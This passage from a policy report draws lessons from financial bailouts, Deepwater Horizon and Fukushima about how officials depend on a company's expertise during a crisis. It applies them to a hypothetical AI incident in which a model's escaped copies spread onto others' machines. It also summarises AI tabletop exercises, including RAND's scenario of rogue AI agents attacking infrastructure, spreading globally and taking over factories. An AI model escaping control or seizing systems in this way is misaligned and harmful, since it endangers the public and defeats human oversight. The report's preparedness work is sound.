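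After the sale, Paulson kept calling people he knew. According to figures quoted by The New Republic, his calendar recorded 13 conversations with Lloyd Blankfein, his successor at Goldman, in August 2007, when part of the market for short-term business loans was seizing up. It recorded six with the head of Lehman, four with JPMorgan's and two with Merrill's. The magazine doubted that Paulson meant any harm, but pointed out that he was mostly hearing one firm's view. The calendar omits calls from his mobile and home telephones, so it may give a distorted picture.

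Paulson and Blankfein spoke about 24 times in the week of the AIG rescue, twice before Paulson had a waiver, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The White House counsel's office and the Treasury each issued a waiver on the afternoon of 17 September, the day after the rescue, according to a Times passage quoted by Naked Capitalism (2014). AIG later paid Goldman about $13 billion.

According to Shine's *Paulson caught in controversy over conversations with Goldman CEO*, a spokeswoman said officials had feared that Morgan Stanley would fail next and then Goldman, the last big independent investment bank. Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs* reports that Paulson told Congress it would have been wrong to recuse himself. He seems to have been right, because a Treasury secretary who could not discuss Goldman that week could not have done his job, and replacing him would have been worse.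 He testified in 2010 that he had supported the rescue of AIG but had no part in deciding what its creditors received.

The waiver itself was harder to defend. The justification was that the government's interest in Paulson's participation clearly outweighed the risk that people would question its integrity. Wechsler (2009), in *Hiring Experts and Giving Ethics Waivers*, thought this was the right test but objected that a Treasury lawyer had applied it to his own boss. The White House's separate waiver partly answers this objection, although its counsel also worked for the administration. Wechsler argued that officials should assume an expert from industry will constantly have conflicts of interest and decide in advance how to handle them. The government had two years to prepare for Paulson's conflicts but dealt with them in an afternoon.

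Besides Paulson, Goldman was linked to the response through Edward Liddy, whom the government chose to run AIG after the rescue. Liddy had sat on Goldman's board for five years and left it on 23 September (Goldman Sachs, 2008). The government needed someone who could run a huge financial company at a few days' notice, and most such people had ties to one of AIG's trading partners.

### Stephen Friedman and the New York Fed's board

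Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks has a board of directors, and the law requires some directors to come from the banks it supervises. Stephen Friedman became chair of the New York Fed's board in January 2008. He was a former chairman of Goldman Sachs who still sat on its board and owned its shares. The Fed did not supervise Goldman at the time. On 21 September Goldman became a bank holding company, which brought it under Fed supervision and immediately made Friedman ineligible for his post under Fed policy.

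*Federal Reserve Bank Governance*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes what followed without naming Friedman. The New York Fed asked for a waiver in October, and officials in Washington granted it on 21 January 2009. Meanwhile, Friedman acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan, and neither the New York Fed nor the officials considering the waiver knew. He resigned on 7 May.

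The New York Fed had worried about finding a new chair in the middle of a crisis. It was also about to lose its president, Geithner, to President-elect Barack Obama's administration, and Friedman would lead the search for Geithner's replacement. American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* identified Friedman from these details. He told Congress that the directors were more like an advisory board and that he had been "walled off" from the AIG decisions. GAO's evidence supports him. Although at least 18 current and former directors had ties to institutions that borrowed from the Fed's emergency programmes, GAO found no sign that the boards had decided who could borrow or on what terms.

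Directors could still influence the response by giving information. When the New York Fed designed a programme to revive the market for commercial paper (short-term company debt), it consulted General Electric, one of the largest issuers, whose chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board. Fed officials said, plausibly, that they would have called the company even if he had not been a director. They also argued that supplying information as an executive did not amount to taking part in the decision. That may be correct in law, but the distinction favours advisers, because it lets them influence a decision without being treated as having taken part in it.

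Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, was also a director of the New York Fed. As Lehman weakened, New York Fed officials concluded that recusal might not prevent the appearance of a conflict of interest, while a public resignation could frighten the markets and hasten the firm's collapse. He resigned from the board shortly before Lehman went bankrupt. A government that suddenly removed a developer's executive from an AI advisory group could cause similar alarm before it had decided what to tell the public.

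### What investors expected from Timothy Geithner

Geithner had spent his career in public service, so he had no former firm to favour, but he had met many financial executives while at the New York Fed. In *The value of connections in turbulent times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) measured what investors thought those relationships were worth. The researchers counted his meetings with each firm's executives in 2007 and 2008, and the boards and similar bodies on which he served with them.

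News that Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November 2008. By the end of Monday, shares in financial firms connected to Geithner had gained about 6% relative to other financial firms, after allowing for how each share normally moved with the market. After ten trading days, the gap was about 12%.

The government announced a new rescue of Citigroup, the firm with the most connections to Geithner, on the Sunday in between, which could have skewed the results. The researchers therefore excluded Citigroup and the 10% of firms whose share prices moved most closely with Citigroup's. The effect remained, but the sample then included only 12 firms connected to Geithner through meetings and eight connected through shared boards.

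Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether investors were simply pleased that someone competent was taking over, which would have helped the weakest firms most. They matched each connected firm with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had previously behaved in the same way, and the two-day gain was still 6%. Connected firms had not gained in this way when the government rescued Bear Stearns or AIG, and firms with ties to the other candidates for the job did not clearly benefit. In January 2009, when Geithner's unpaid taxes threatened his confirmation, connected firms fell behind the others by 7.9 percentage points in four trading days.

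The researchers thought corruption was implausible. They also doubted that Geithner had absorbed Wall Street's general outlook, since that would not explain a difference between firms of similar size. They concluded that in a crisis an official with wide discretion takes advice from people he knows and hires some of them. Goldman's shares fell slightly more than the market when President Bush nominated Paulson in 2006, before the crisis. This fits their explanation, but it is only one case.

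With so few connected firms, one or two can change the results substantially. A test that gave less weight to extreme results showed no significant effect over the first two days, and leaving out the investment firm Blackstone weakened some of the estimates. The study measures what investors expected, and they may have been wrong about Geithner. Still, it is reasonable evidence that investors thought access was valuable, and officials in an AI emergency would have at least as much discretion. The New York Fed later began keeping a record of calls with its directors and what they were about, and an AI agency could easily do the same.

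### BlackRock and the other contractors

The Fed's $29 billion loan in the Bear Stearns deal went to a new company, Maiden Lane, which held about $30 billion of mortgage-related assets that JPMorgan didn't want. The New York Fed had little experience managing such assets. It hired BlackRock, a large investment manager, within days and without competitive bidding. Later in 2008, BlackRock also took on Maiden Lane II and III, which borrowed about $44 billion from the New York Fed to buy the assets behind AIG's losses.

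BlackRock had the analysts and software to value thousands of complicated securities quickly. But it also had a potential conflict of interest, because Merrill Lynch, which owned almost half of BlackRock, was one of the banks paid in full through Maiden Lane III. By 2012 the New York Fed had recovered all three Maiden Lane loans with interest. That is a good result, but rising markets helped, and it doesn't show whether each decision was unbiased.

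A July 2011 GAO review found that the regional Fed banks had awarded 103 contracts, worth $659.4 million, for work on the Fed's emergency programmes between 2008 and 2010. The New York Fed awarded almost two-thirds of its contracts without competition, including eight of the ten largest, and these accounted for 79% of what it paid. The largest, worth about $108 million, went to Morgan Stanley, which was borrowing from the Fed at the time, for advice on AIG.

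The New York Fed's main safeguard was the information barrier. BlackRock's staff on the Maiden Lane work could not share what they learned with colleagues who traded for other clients. Contracts also required firms to disclose conflicts and let the New York Fed inspect their compliance. GAO found that the New York Fed had no written guidance on which protections a contract should include, and that some of its inspections took place as late as a year after the work had begun.

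The Fed's own employees also had conflicts of interest. Its ethics rules did not specifically bar them from holding shares in some of the non-bank firms it was rescuing, because nobody had expected it to rescue such firms. Senior officials owned stock in some of these firms, according to POGO's *Three Takeaway Lessons from GAO Audit of Federal Reserve*. One was William Dudley, who ran the markets group and later succeeded Geithner. In September 2008 he received a waiver to keep his investments in AIG and General Electric, partly because selling them then could also have looked improper.

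The Treasury's bailout programme, which Congress approved in October 2008, had stricter rules. Congress required the Treasury to regulate conflicts of interest, and in January 2009 the Treasury told contractors to disclose their conflicts, submit a plan for dealing with them and certify that key staff had no personal conflicts. The rules mattered because the programme relied heavily on outside firms, to which the Treasury had committed more than $900 million by June 2012, according to GAO. But the Treasury issued the rules three months after the programme began, when some of the most urgent work was over.

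The New York Fed hired BlackRock again in March 2020, when the pandemic froze the bond market, and again skipped competitive bidding because of the urgency. BlackRock was to help it buy company bonds and exchange-traded funds (baskets of bonds that trade like shares), even though BlackRock was one of the largest sellers of those funds. The firm agreed not to profit from fees on any of its own funds that the Fed bought. It probably benefited anyway, because private investors invested heavily in its funds after the Fed announced its plans. The Fed limited BlackRock's discretion by publishing rules for what it would buy, and ended up with only about $14 billion of bonds and funds.

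In 2020, BlackRock mainly carried out purchases under rules the Fed had written and could check. Officials could use a cloud company in much the same way to find and delete escaped copies of a model. Information barriers would be less useful with an AI evaluator. BlackRock had thousands of employees and could assign a separate team to the Fed, whereas an evaluator with a few dozen researchers might need the same person to advise the government on a developer's model and test that developer's next one. Barriers also only stop people from passing on information, and don't remove their employer's own interest in the outcome.

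### How the FDIC takes over a bank

The FDIC insures bank deposits and has several thousand permanent employees. When regulators close a bank, they appoint the FDIC as receiver, which gives it control of the bank's assets, records and staff. It can sell the bank at once or run it through a temporary "bridge bank" until it finds a buyer. FDIC staff often have weeks to prepare before they arrive on a Friday evening and try to reopen the bank under new ownership on Monday.

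Officials had about a day to respond to the run on Silicon Valley Bank. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. The next morning they were trying to withdraw $100 billion more when California's regulator closed the bank and the FDIC took control. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, and the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC agreed to protect all deposits at both banks, including those above the usual insurance limit. Both banks reopened on Monday under the FDIC's control.

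Bankers tried a rescue of their own that week. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic, another struggling lender, to show confidence in it. The deposits kept it open for about six more weeks. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same morning.

At Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC replaced the chief executive but offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. The people who understood the bank's systems kept working and answered to a public agency, whereas the safety researcher in the hypothetical case would still answer to the developer. Shareholders usually lose everything when a bank fails, so bank employees also have little stock value left to protect, but her shares could still be worth a lot if the incident drew little public attention.

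The FDIC still used contractors. In April 2023 it hired BlackRock to sell securities with a face value of $114 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. By then the FDIC owned the assets and the emergency was over, so it could take its time and check BlackRock's work.

The 2023 bank failures also showed that permanent staff and good data aren't always enough. The Fed's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from Fed examiners, who had been too slow to force changes. In the FDIC's New York region, about 40% of the posts for supervising large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary employees since 2020. The FDIC charged other banks to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, initially estimated at $16 billion.

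Even so, these agencies started with advantages that no AI authority has. The Fed employs hundreds of economists, who can challenge a banker's claim that a market is about to collapse. Banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and examiners work full-time on the largest ones, so officials know a good deal about a bank before it gets into trouble. By contrast, CAISI sees a developer's models when the developer agrees to show them. Bank regulators also have a legal trigger, which AI officials still lack. If a bank's capital falls below a set level, the law generally requires regulators to close it or take similar action within 90 days.

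A receiver that took over an AI developer would gain the logs, the stop commands and the engineers' time, which is most of what officials would lack on the first night, but not control of copies of its models on other people's machines. Congress would first have to create the power to appoint one. In finance, it gave the FDIC authority to wind down large non-bank firms like Lehman and AIG only in July 2010, nearly two years after both had needed it.

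## Accidents where the operator held the expertise

The FDIC can dismiss a failed bank's managers because its own staff know how to run a bank. The US government had nobody who could close the Deepwater Horizon well, a mile under the sea, when it blew out in 2010, and the Japanese government had nobody who could run the crippled Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. In both accidents the company at fault kept doing the technical work because it had the engineers and the equipment. Officials also depended on the company for basic facts, which caused much more trouble than depending on it for the technical work.

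### BP as the responsible party

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil leaked from the well until 15 July.

Under US law, the company that leases the site of an offshore oil spill is the "responsible party". It pays for the response and does much of the work, while a federal coordinator directs the response and can issue legally binding orders. Congress strengthened these rules in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who became national incident commander ten days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, sent BP 17 directives, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010).

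*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff paper from the presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, explains the reasoning for relying on the operator. The company knows its own facility best, and making it pay at once is more efficient than suing it later. BP faced a fine for every barrel spilled, so it wanted to stop the leak as much as the public did. But the fine also gave BP a reason to prefer a low estimate of the leak. At the basic maximum of $1,000 a barrel, the difference between 5,000 and 60,000 barrels a day was worth $55 million a day.

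By late May many people wanted the government to take over from BP, and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had threatened to push the company out of the way. When a reporter asked about this in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Robert Gibbs, Admiral Thad Allen* (2010), Allen said it would raise the question "to replace them with what?" He thought there was probably a legal way to remove BP but wouldn't recommend it, because the technology was "not replicated inside the federal government", as he said in PBS's *Coast Guard's Allen Outlines Roles of BP, Government in Gulf Oil Cleanup*. He had also asked the heads of other oil companies whether they would do anything differently, and seems to have concluded that they wouldn't.

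The drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most five people in Houston overseeing BP's work on the well. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior Interior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company, according to the commission's *Stopping the Spill*. Another company would have had less to hide than BP but would have known less about this well.

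### Attempts to close the well

BP first used remotely operated vehicles to try to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well. After nearly ten days, a Transocean representative realised that his company had changed the plumbing without properly recording it, and that the engineers had been working on the wrong valve. On 7 May BP tried to place a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak, but slushy crystals of gas and water clogged it on the way down. BP had told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". A BP executive later said that the company's engineers had put it at 50% at best.

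Between 26 and 28 May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had publicly put its chances of success at 60–70%, but a contractor who worked on it thought they were "tiny". Energy Secretary Steven Chu's scientists considered it risky to also fire rubber and golf balls into the blowout preventer, and the day before the top kill began, BP assured him that it would not. BP did so anyway, apparently after mud alone had failed.

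The government was formally in control throughout. On 27 May President Obama said that BP was "operating at our direction" and that officials had to approve every key action in advance, according to the White House's *Deepwater BP Oil Spill*. But until then the officials who approved BP's procedures had mostly checked them for safety hazards, without trying to judge whether a plan would work or whether BP should try something else.

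After the top kill failed, BP's engineers met through the night to find out why, partly behind closed doors. A Coast Guard admiral and the regulator's regional director, Lars Herbst, walked into one meeting and said they had a right to be there. BP's staff were surprised, because officials had apparently never insisted on attending before. The commission's staff thought this was a turning point.

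Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had been gathering a team since 10 May. It included staff from three national laboratories and outside scientists, some with no experience of oil wells. The team had no formal place in the command structure and needed weeks to learn the subject. The laboratory staff worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the regulators on the third. One regulator who was there for more than two months never dealt with the laboratory staff. BP answered the government's questions but didn't volunteer information, so officials had to know what to ask for. From 19 June BP had to submit its plans for review before acting.

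BP's head of engineering complained that theoretical scientists misjudged practical risks and slowed the work down. Some of the government's own engineers in Houston also found Chu's outside advisers distracting, and gave the example of a pressure gauge that BP installed at the advisers' request and that probably didn't work. But according to another paper by the commission's staff, readings from what appears to be the same gauge produced the first accurate estimate of the leak. Chu's team also made BP plan for the worst case, which it hadn't done consistently before.

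In June, officials began to consult BP's competitors more often, sometimes in conference calls with 30 or more people. BP thought its rivals had a conflict of interest, and some officials partly agreed. The rivals' engineers worried about legal liability and rarely saw private data. An engineer from a rival AI developer would probably also worry about liability and rarely see private data.

### The dispute over the capped well

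By 12 July BP had fitted a new set of valves that could shut the well completely. But if the well was damaged below the sea floor, closing the top could force oil sideways into the rock and up through the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible.

The government and BP therefore agreed in advance how to interpret a test. If the pressure in the closed well stayed below 6,000 pounds per square inch, serious damage was likely and BP would reopen the well within six hours. The test could run for 48 hours if the pressure rose above 7,500, and for 24 hours if it was in between. Two hours before the test was due to start, Exxon and Shell raised risks that nobody had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day while other experts checked those risks.

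BP closed the valves on the afternoon of 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. After an hour and a half of discussion, Chu's advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. BP heard this and called Herbst, who looked at the data and agreed with BP that the well should stay shut overnight. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, then persuaded the decision-makers to wait by reminding them that they had already agreed to allow 24 hours if they saw a reading like this one.

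That evening a government scientist in Houston photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent the photo to Paul Hsieh, a colleague at the US Geological Survey in California. Hsieh worked overnight and found that the reservoir had lost more pressure than expected, which could explain the reading without a significant leak. BP made a similar argument the next morning. The well stayed shut, and BP later sealed it permanently.

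BP was right that first evening, contrary to Chu's advisers. If officials had dismissed BP's view because of its conflict of interest, they would have restarted the spill. They could take that view seriously because Hsieh, a government scientist, had checked it, although BP had warned staff not to share the test data, which it considered market-sensitive. The agreed thresholds also gave Hsieh the night he needed for his analysis. An AI agency and a developer could agree on similar thresholds, such as how many unexplained copies would justify cutting off a cloud region, but they would have to do so before an incident.

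### How much oil was leaking

The official estimates rose more than fiftyfold over the summer. Most of the figures come from the commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*.

| Date in 2010 | Barrels a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, with no supporting data |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A scientist at NOAA, the US ocean agency |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, possibly 25,000 | A group of government and outside scientists |
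| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | The same group |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | The group and Chu's team |
| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 by mid-July | The group and Chu's team, from pressure in the new cap |

BP's internal estimates were much higher than the early official figures. A document it gave to congressional investigators in May put the expected flow at 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day and the theoretical maximum at 60,000. On 1 May BP asked scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about work that would have included measuring the flow, but it cancelled the project to concentrate on the dome. BP also controlled all the underwater vehicles at the well, so nobody could measure the flow without its help.

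On 12 May BP released 30 seconds of video of the leak. Within a day, three academics had used it to estimate that tens of thousands of barrels of oil and gas were escaping daily. BP replied that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. The Woods Hole team finally took its measurements on 31 May, with the Coast Guard's help, and eventually calculated a flow of 59,200 barrels of oil a day. NOAA scientists and their colleagues later arrived at a similar figure using only chemical measurements.

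The government was also to blame. The NOAA scientist had sent his rough, one-page estimate to warn that 1,000 was far too low, but officials used his figure for a month. When the new group published its first range, it left out members' upper estimates, several of which exceeded 50,000. Officials said they had always planned the clean-up for a much larger spill, but they never told the public how large.

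The low figures probably affected the work on the well. BP's head of engineering recalled that the top kill was unlikely to succeed if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing, and the national laboratories had modelled it using 5,000. When it failed, BP mainly blamed damage to the well, and the government found this plausible enough to shelve plans to close the well from the top. Several government scientists now think the flow was too strong for the mud. Better figures might therefore have led to an earlier attempt to cap the well, though engineers would still have needed time to build and test the equipment.

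The prospect of penalties did not make BP candid about the oil flow in May 2010, when officials needed the figures. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including obstructing Congress by withholding and misstating information about the flow, and to pay $525 million to settle a civil case over misleading investors about it. In 2015 a federal judge found that about 3.2 million barrels had entered the Gulf, fewer than the government had estimated, and BP settled the pollution fines for $5.5 billion.

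### The Fukushima disaster

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Fuel melted in three reactors over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

Under Japan's emergency plan, officials and TEPCO were supposed to run the response together from a centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's communications, and it had no filters to keep out radiation, so its staff soon had to leave. In Tokyo, Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his ministers got most of their information from TEPCO's liaison staff and from the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which itself depended on TEPCO.

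The regulator failed as an adviser. Its head, Nobuaki Terasaka, had studied economics and couldn't answer Kan's technical questions. Its inspectors left the plant the morning after the tsunami, returned the next day on a minister's orders and soon left again. The government's inquiry found that hardly any of the regulator's emergency staff in Tokyo knew that TEPCO's headquarters had a live video link to the plant. They didn't think to send someone to the headquarters, a short distance away. The parliamentary inquiry traced the problem to the years before the accident, when TEPCO had used its greater expertise to weaken or delay regulation.

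Kan's other official adviser was Haruki Madarame, an engineer who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission. On the morning of 12 March, he told Kan there would be no hydrogen explosion. The first reactor building blew up that afternoon. Madarame had the technical training Terasaka lacked, but he had very little data from the plant.

By then Kan had flown to Fukushima to find out why TEPCO hadn't released pressure from a reactor, as ministers had agreed it should. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that his visit took up the plant managers' time and confused the chain of command. That evening TEPCO's representative in Kan's office told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into the reactor because Kan hadn't approved it. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping. TEPCO's headquarters didn't know this, and in May the company announced that the pumping had stopped for 55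 minutes. It corrected the statement a few days later.

Kan no longer trusted his official advisers, so in the second half of March he appointed several of his own, including nuclear engineers from the university where he had studied. He could question them freely, but they couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactors any better than Madarame could. One of them, the radiation expert Toshiso Kosako, resigned in tears at the end of April over the radiation limit the government had set for schools.

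The most disputed decision came early on 15 March, after TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers about withdrawing staff from the plant and they thought he meant everyone. Kan summoned Shimizu and refused, then went to TEPCO's headquarters before dawn and set up a joint office where officials could follow the video link themselves. The parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO had never planned a complete withdrawal and that Kan could not claim to have prevented one. The government's inquiry could not establish that TEPCO had considered one. Both blamed Shimizu for being unclear, and a third, private inquiry gave Kan more credit. Whatever TEPCO had intended, the misunderstanding was a good reason to put officials inside the company, and they could have gone there on the first night.

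TEPCO's staff remained indispensable. Soldiers and firefighters could spray water on the buildings from outside, but only TEPCO's operators knew the valves, pipes and controls. The company was a much less reliable source of facts. By 14 March its engineers had estimated that more than half the fuel in one reactor was damaged, well above the 5% threshold for a meltdown in its own manual. TEPCO didn't publicly acknowledge a meltdown until May. In 2016 a panel that TEPCO had appointed found that Shimizu had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown", and TEPCO apologised for what its president called a cover-up. The panel suspected that the prime minister's office had asked for this, which Kan and his chief spokesman denied.

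Outsiders could at least measure the radiation. American aircraft mapped it from 17 March and the US government sent Japan the maps, but the Japanese agencies that received them did not pass them on to Kan's office. Some residents had fled north-west, into the area with the heaviest fallout. The Japanese government's inquiry thought that the country's own computer forecasts could have helped people choose a safer direction. The parliamentary inquiry doubted this, because the forecasters had no data on how much radiation the plant was releasing.

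### Relying on a company to act and to report

Governments could not do without BP and TEPCO as operators, but could not safely rely on them alone for facts. A government can leave a company's engineers at the controls and also get information from other sources. BP's interests were close to the public's when it chose how to close the well, as CrowdStrike's were when it repaired its faulty update. The gap was much wider when BP estimated the size of the leak. A company can also be wrong without meaning to deceive anyone, as Transocean was about its plumbing and TEPCO's headquarters was about the seawater.

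The commission's staff suggested overseeing the company more closely wherever its interests diverge from the public's, and having independent scientists measure the flow. The second suggestion is much harder to follow for AI. Oil flow is a physical quantity, and three academics could estimate it from half a minute of video. In Friday's incident, there is no comparable way to count undiscovered copies or predict what the model will do next.

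Officials would have some partial substitutes, such as cloud companies' searches of their own servers and the victims' intrusion records. If the developer claimed that the copies were confined to three companies, finding one at a fourth would disprove the claim. Finding no further copies wouldn't prove it, though, and the developer's own logs would do so only if officials knew the logs were complete.

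The best remaining option is probably to send officials to the developer's office on the first night, as Kan did too late, and have them read the logs as they come in. These officials would already have to know the subject well enough to know what to ask for, since Chu's scientists took about a month to learn enough to challenge BP's engineers.

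## What exercises have shown

A tabletop exercise, in which officials and experts talk through an invented emergency, is the cheapest way to find out before a real one whether officials know what to ask a developer. Since 2024, organisers have published at least some information about more than 20 such exercises on AI. Participants repeatedly wanted information or technical help from AI companies, but company staff took part in only a few of the exercises.

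### RAND's rogue-agent scenario

RAND has run crisis exercises called "The Day After" since the 1990s, first about nuclear weapons and later about cyberattacks. Some players in the cyber exercises came from the telecommunications and computing industries, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND now uses the format for AI, in a series called Infinite Potential. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours, without preparing, to discuss a crisis and then a later, usually worse stage of it.

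*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. In the first half, a massive cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power controls, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

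The players most wanted to know who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI agent, and they could hardly do both. They looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres. But they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also thought the government would need the companies that built and ran the affected machines to shut them down selectively. Their ideas for attacking the agent ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A group that included a cloud engineer might have had more options between those two.

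Players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly. Some suggested building that capability inside government, while others preferred partnering rapidly with AI labs, because most of the talent works there. The four groups did not settle the question.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, mainly from RAND, other think tanks and universities. RAND's breakdown has no category for developers' staff. A subject-matter expert briefed the players and answered their questions, help that a real committee might lack. In a real incident, the person best able to provide it would probably work for the developer. The exercise therefore tested the easier problem of how officials would decide with a neutral adviser.

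The exercise also left out the first night of the incident. The players were senior advisers meeting after the attack had become a national crisis. The second half jumped ahead a week, skipping the period when other people would presumably have been reading logs and debating legal questions with lawyers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington in April 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab. Players representing bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was no plan or manual for such a situation, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every scenario.

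*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of an exercise, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Once a virus is spreading, public health agencies have most of the useful knowledge, and governments need the AI developer mainly to find out who else might make such a virus.

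### European officials and the company they had funded

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in a similar format in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

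The officials had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had a conflict of interest, because acting against the company meant damaging a national asset and admitting that the government had backed it without proper oversight. This gave them their own reasons to believe the developer's reassurances.

The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. In the second half, a rival company released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The government then lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer, because the attackers no longer needed FlowGPT.

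Shamir and colleagues list independent technical capacity among the priorities and suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. AISI, a government testing body, helped develop the exercises and would benefit if ministers accepted the case for independent evaluators. The case is still good, as BP's early figures for the oil leak showed.

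Two other European exercises dealt with attackers who use AI. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day NATO exercise in Poland in which Ukrainian specialists played an enemy that combined blackouts, floods and a banking failure with AI-generated propaganda. NATO's teams won two of the three scenarios. Yvonne Rotter, a German officer, said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A British study by CETaS, a security research centre, combined an incident simulation with 25 interviews. It recommended severity thresholds and formal data-sharing with AI companies, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). In both cases, the organisers were at least as worried about coordination as about technical knowledge.

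### Exercises with AI companies in the room

CISA held its first exercise with AI companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, and the companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The companies' staff apparently played themselves. CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is normal but makes it hard to judge how demanding the exercise was. CyberScoop quoted CISA official Clayton Romans as saying that part of the task was to establish a shared vocabulary with companies new to this work.

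Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft of CISA's guide to working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. CISA published the guide in January 2025 and promised to update it regularly. The guide explains how companies can share information voluntarily and gives nobody new powers. CISA has lost staff since then, so some of the working relationships from 2024 have probably been lost too.

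In a US Army exercise, companies acted more clearly as advisers. Executives from 14 technology firms considered a scenario set in 2027, in which an enemy's AI attacks military networks faster than people can defend them. Each executive suggested what to do, and officers asked questions, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Afterwards the Army planned to buy some AI tools identified through the exercise, from products industry had already developed. It also began working out when to let AI agents act without a human.

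Companies that sell AI tools have a commercial interest in both outcomes. They may still have been right, since people struggle to keep up with automated attacks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who runs Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 lessons, none of them a product. But 14 executives from one industry probably lean the same way, so the Army might have learned more by also inviting someone who opposed giving agents more freedom.

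In May 2026, leaders of several frontier labs joined officials from six federal agencies and senior congressional staff at Sunnylands, a retreat in California. RAND helped organise the meeting, which included a simulated "cyber surprise". Sunnylands (2026) reported shared concern about whether existing systems could keep up. The discussions were off the record, which probably made the lab leaders more candid, but also means other governments can't learn what the labs offered to do or whether the officials believed them.

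Developers also run their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been planning for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The planning is mainly about educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not consider inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well practise technical shutdowns too, but officials who ask a developer for advice after a catastrophe should expect it to have already thought about regulation.

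### Exercises as evidence

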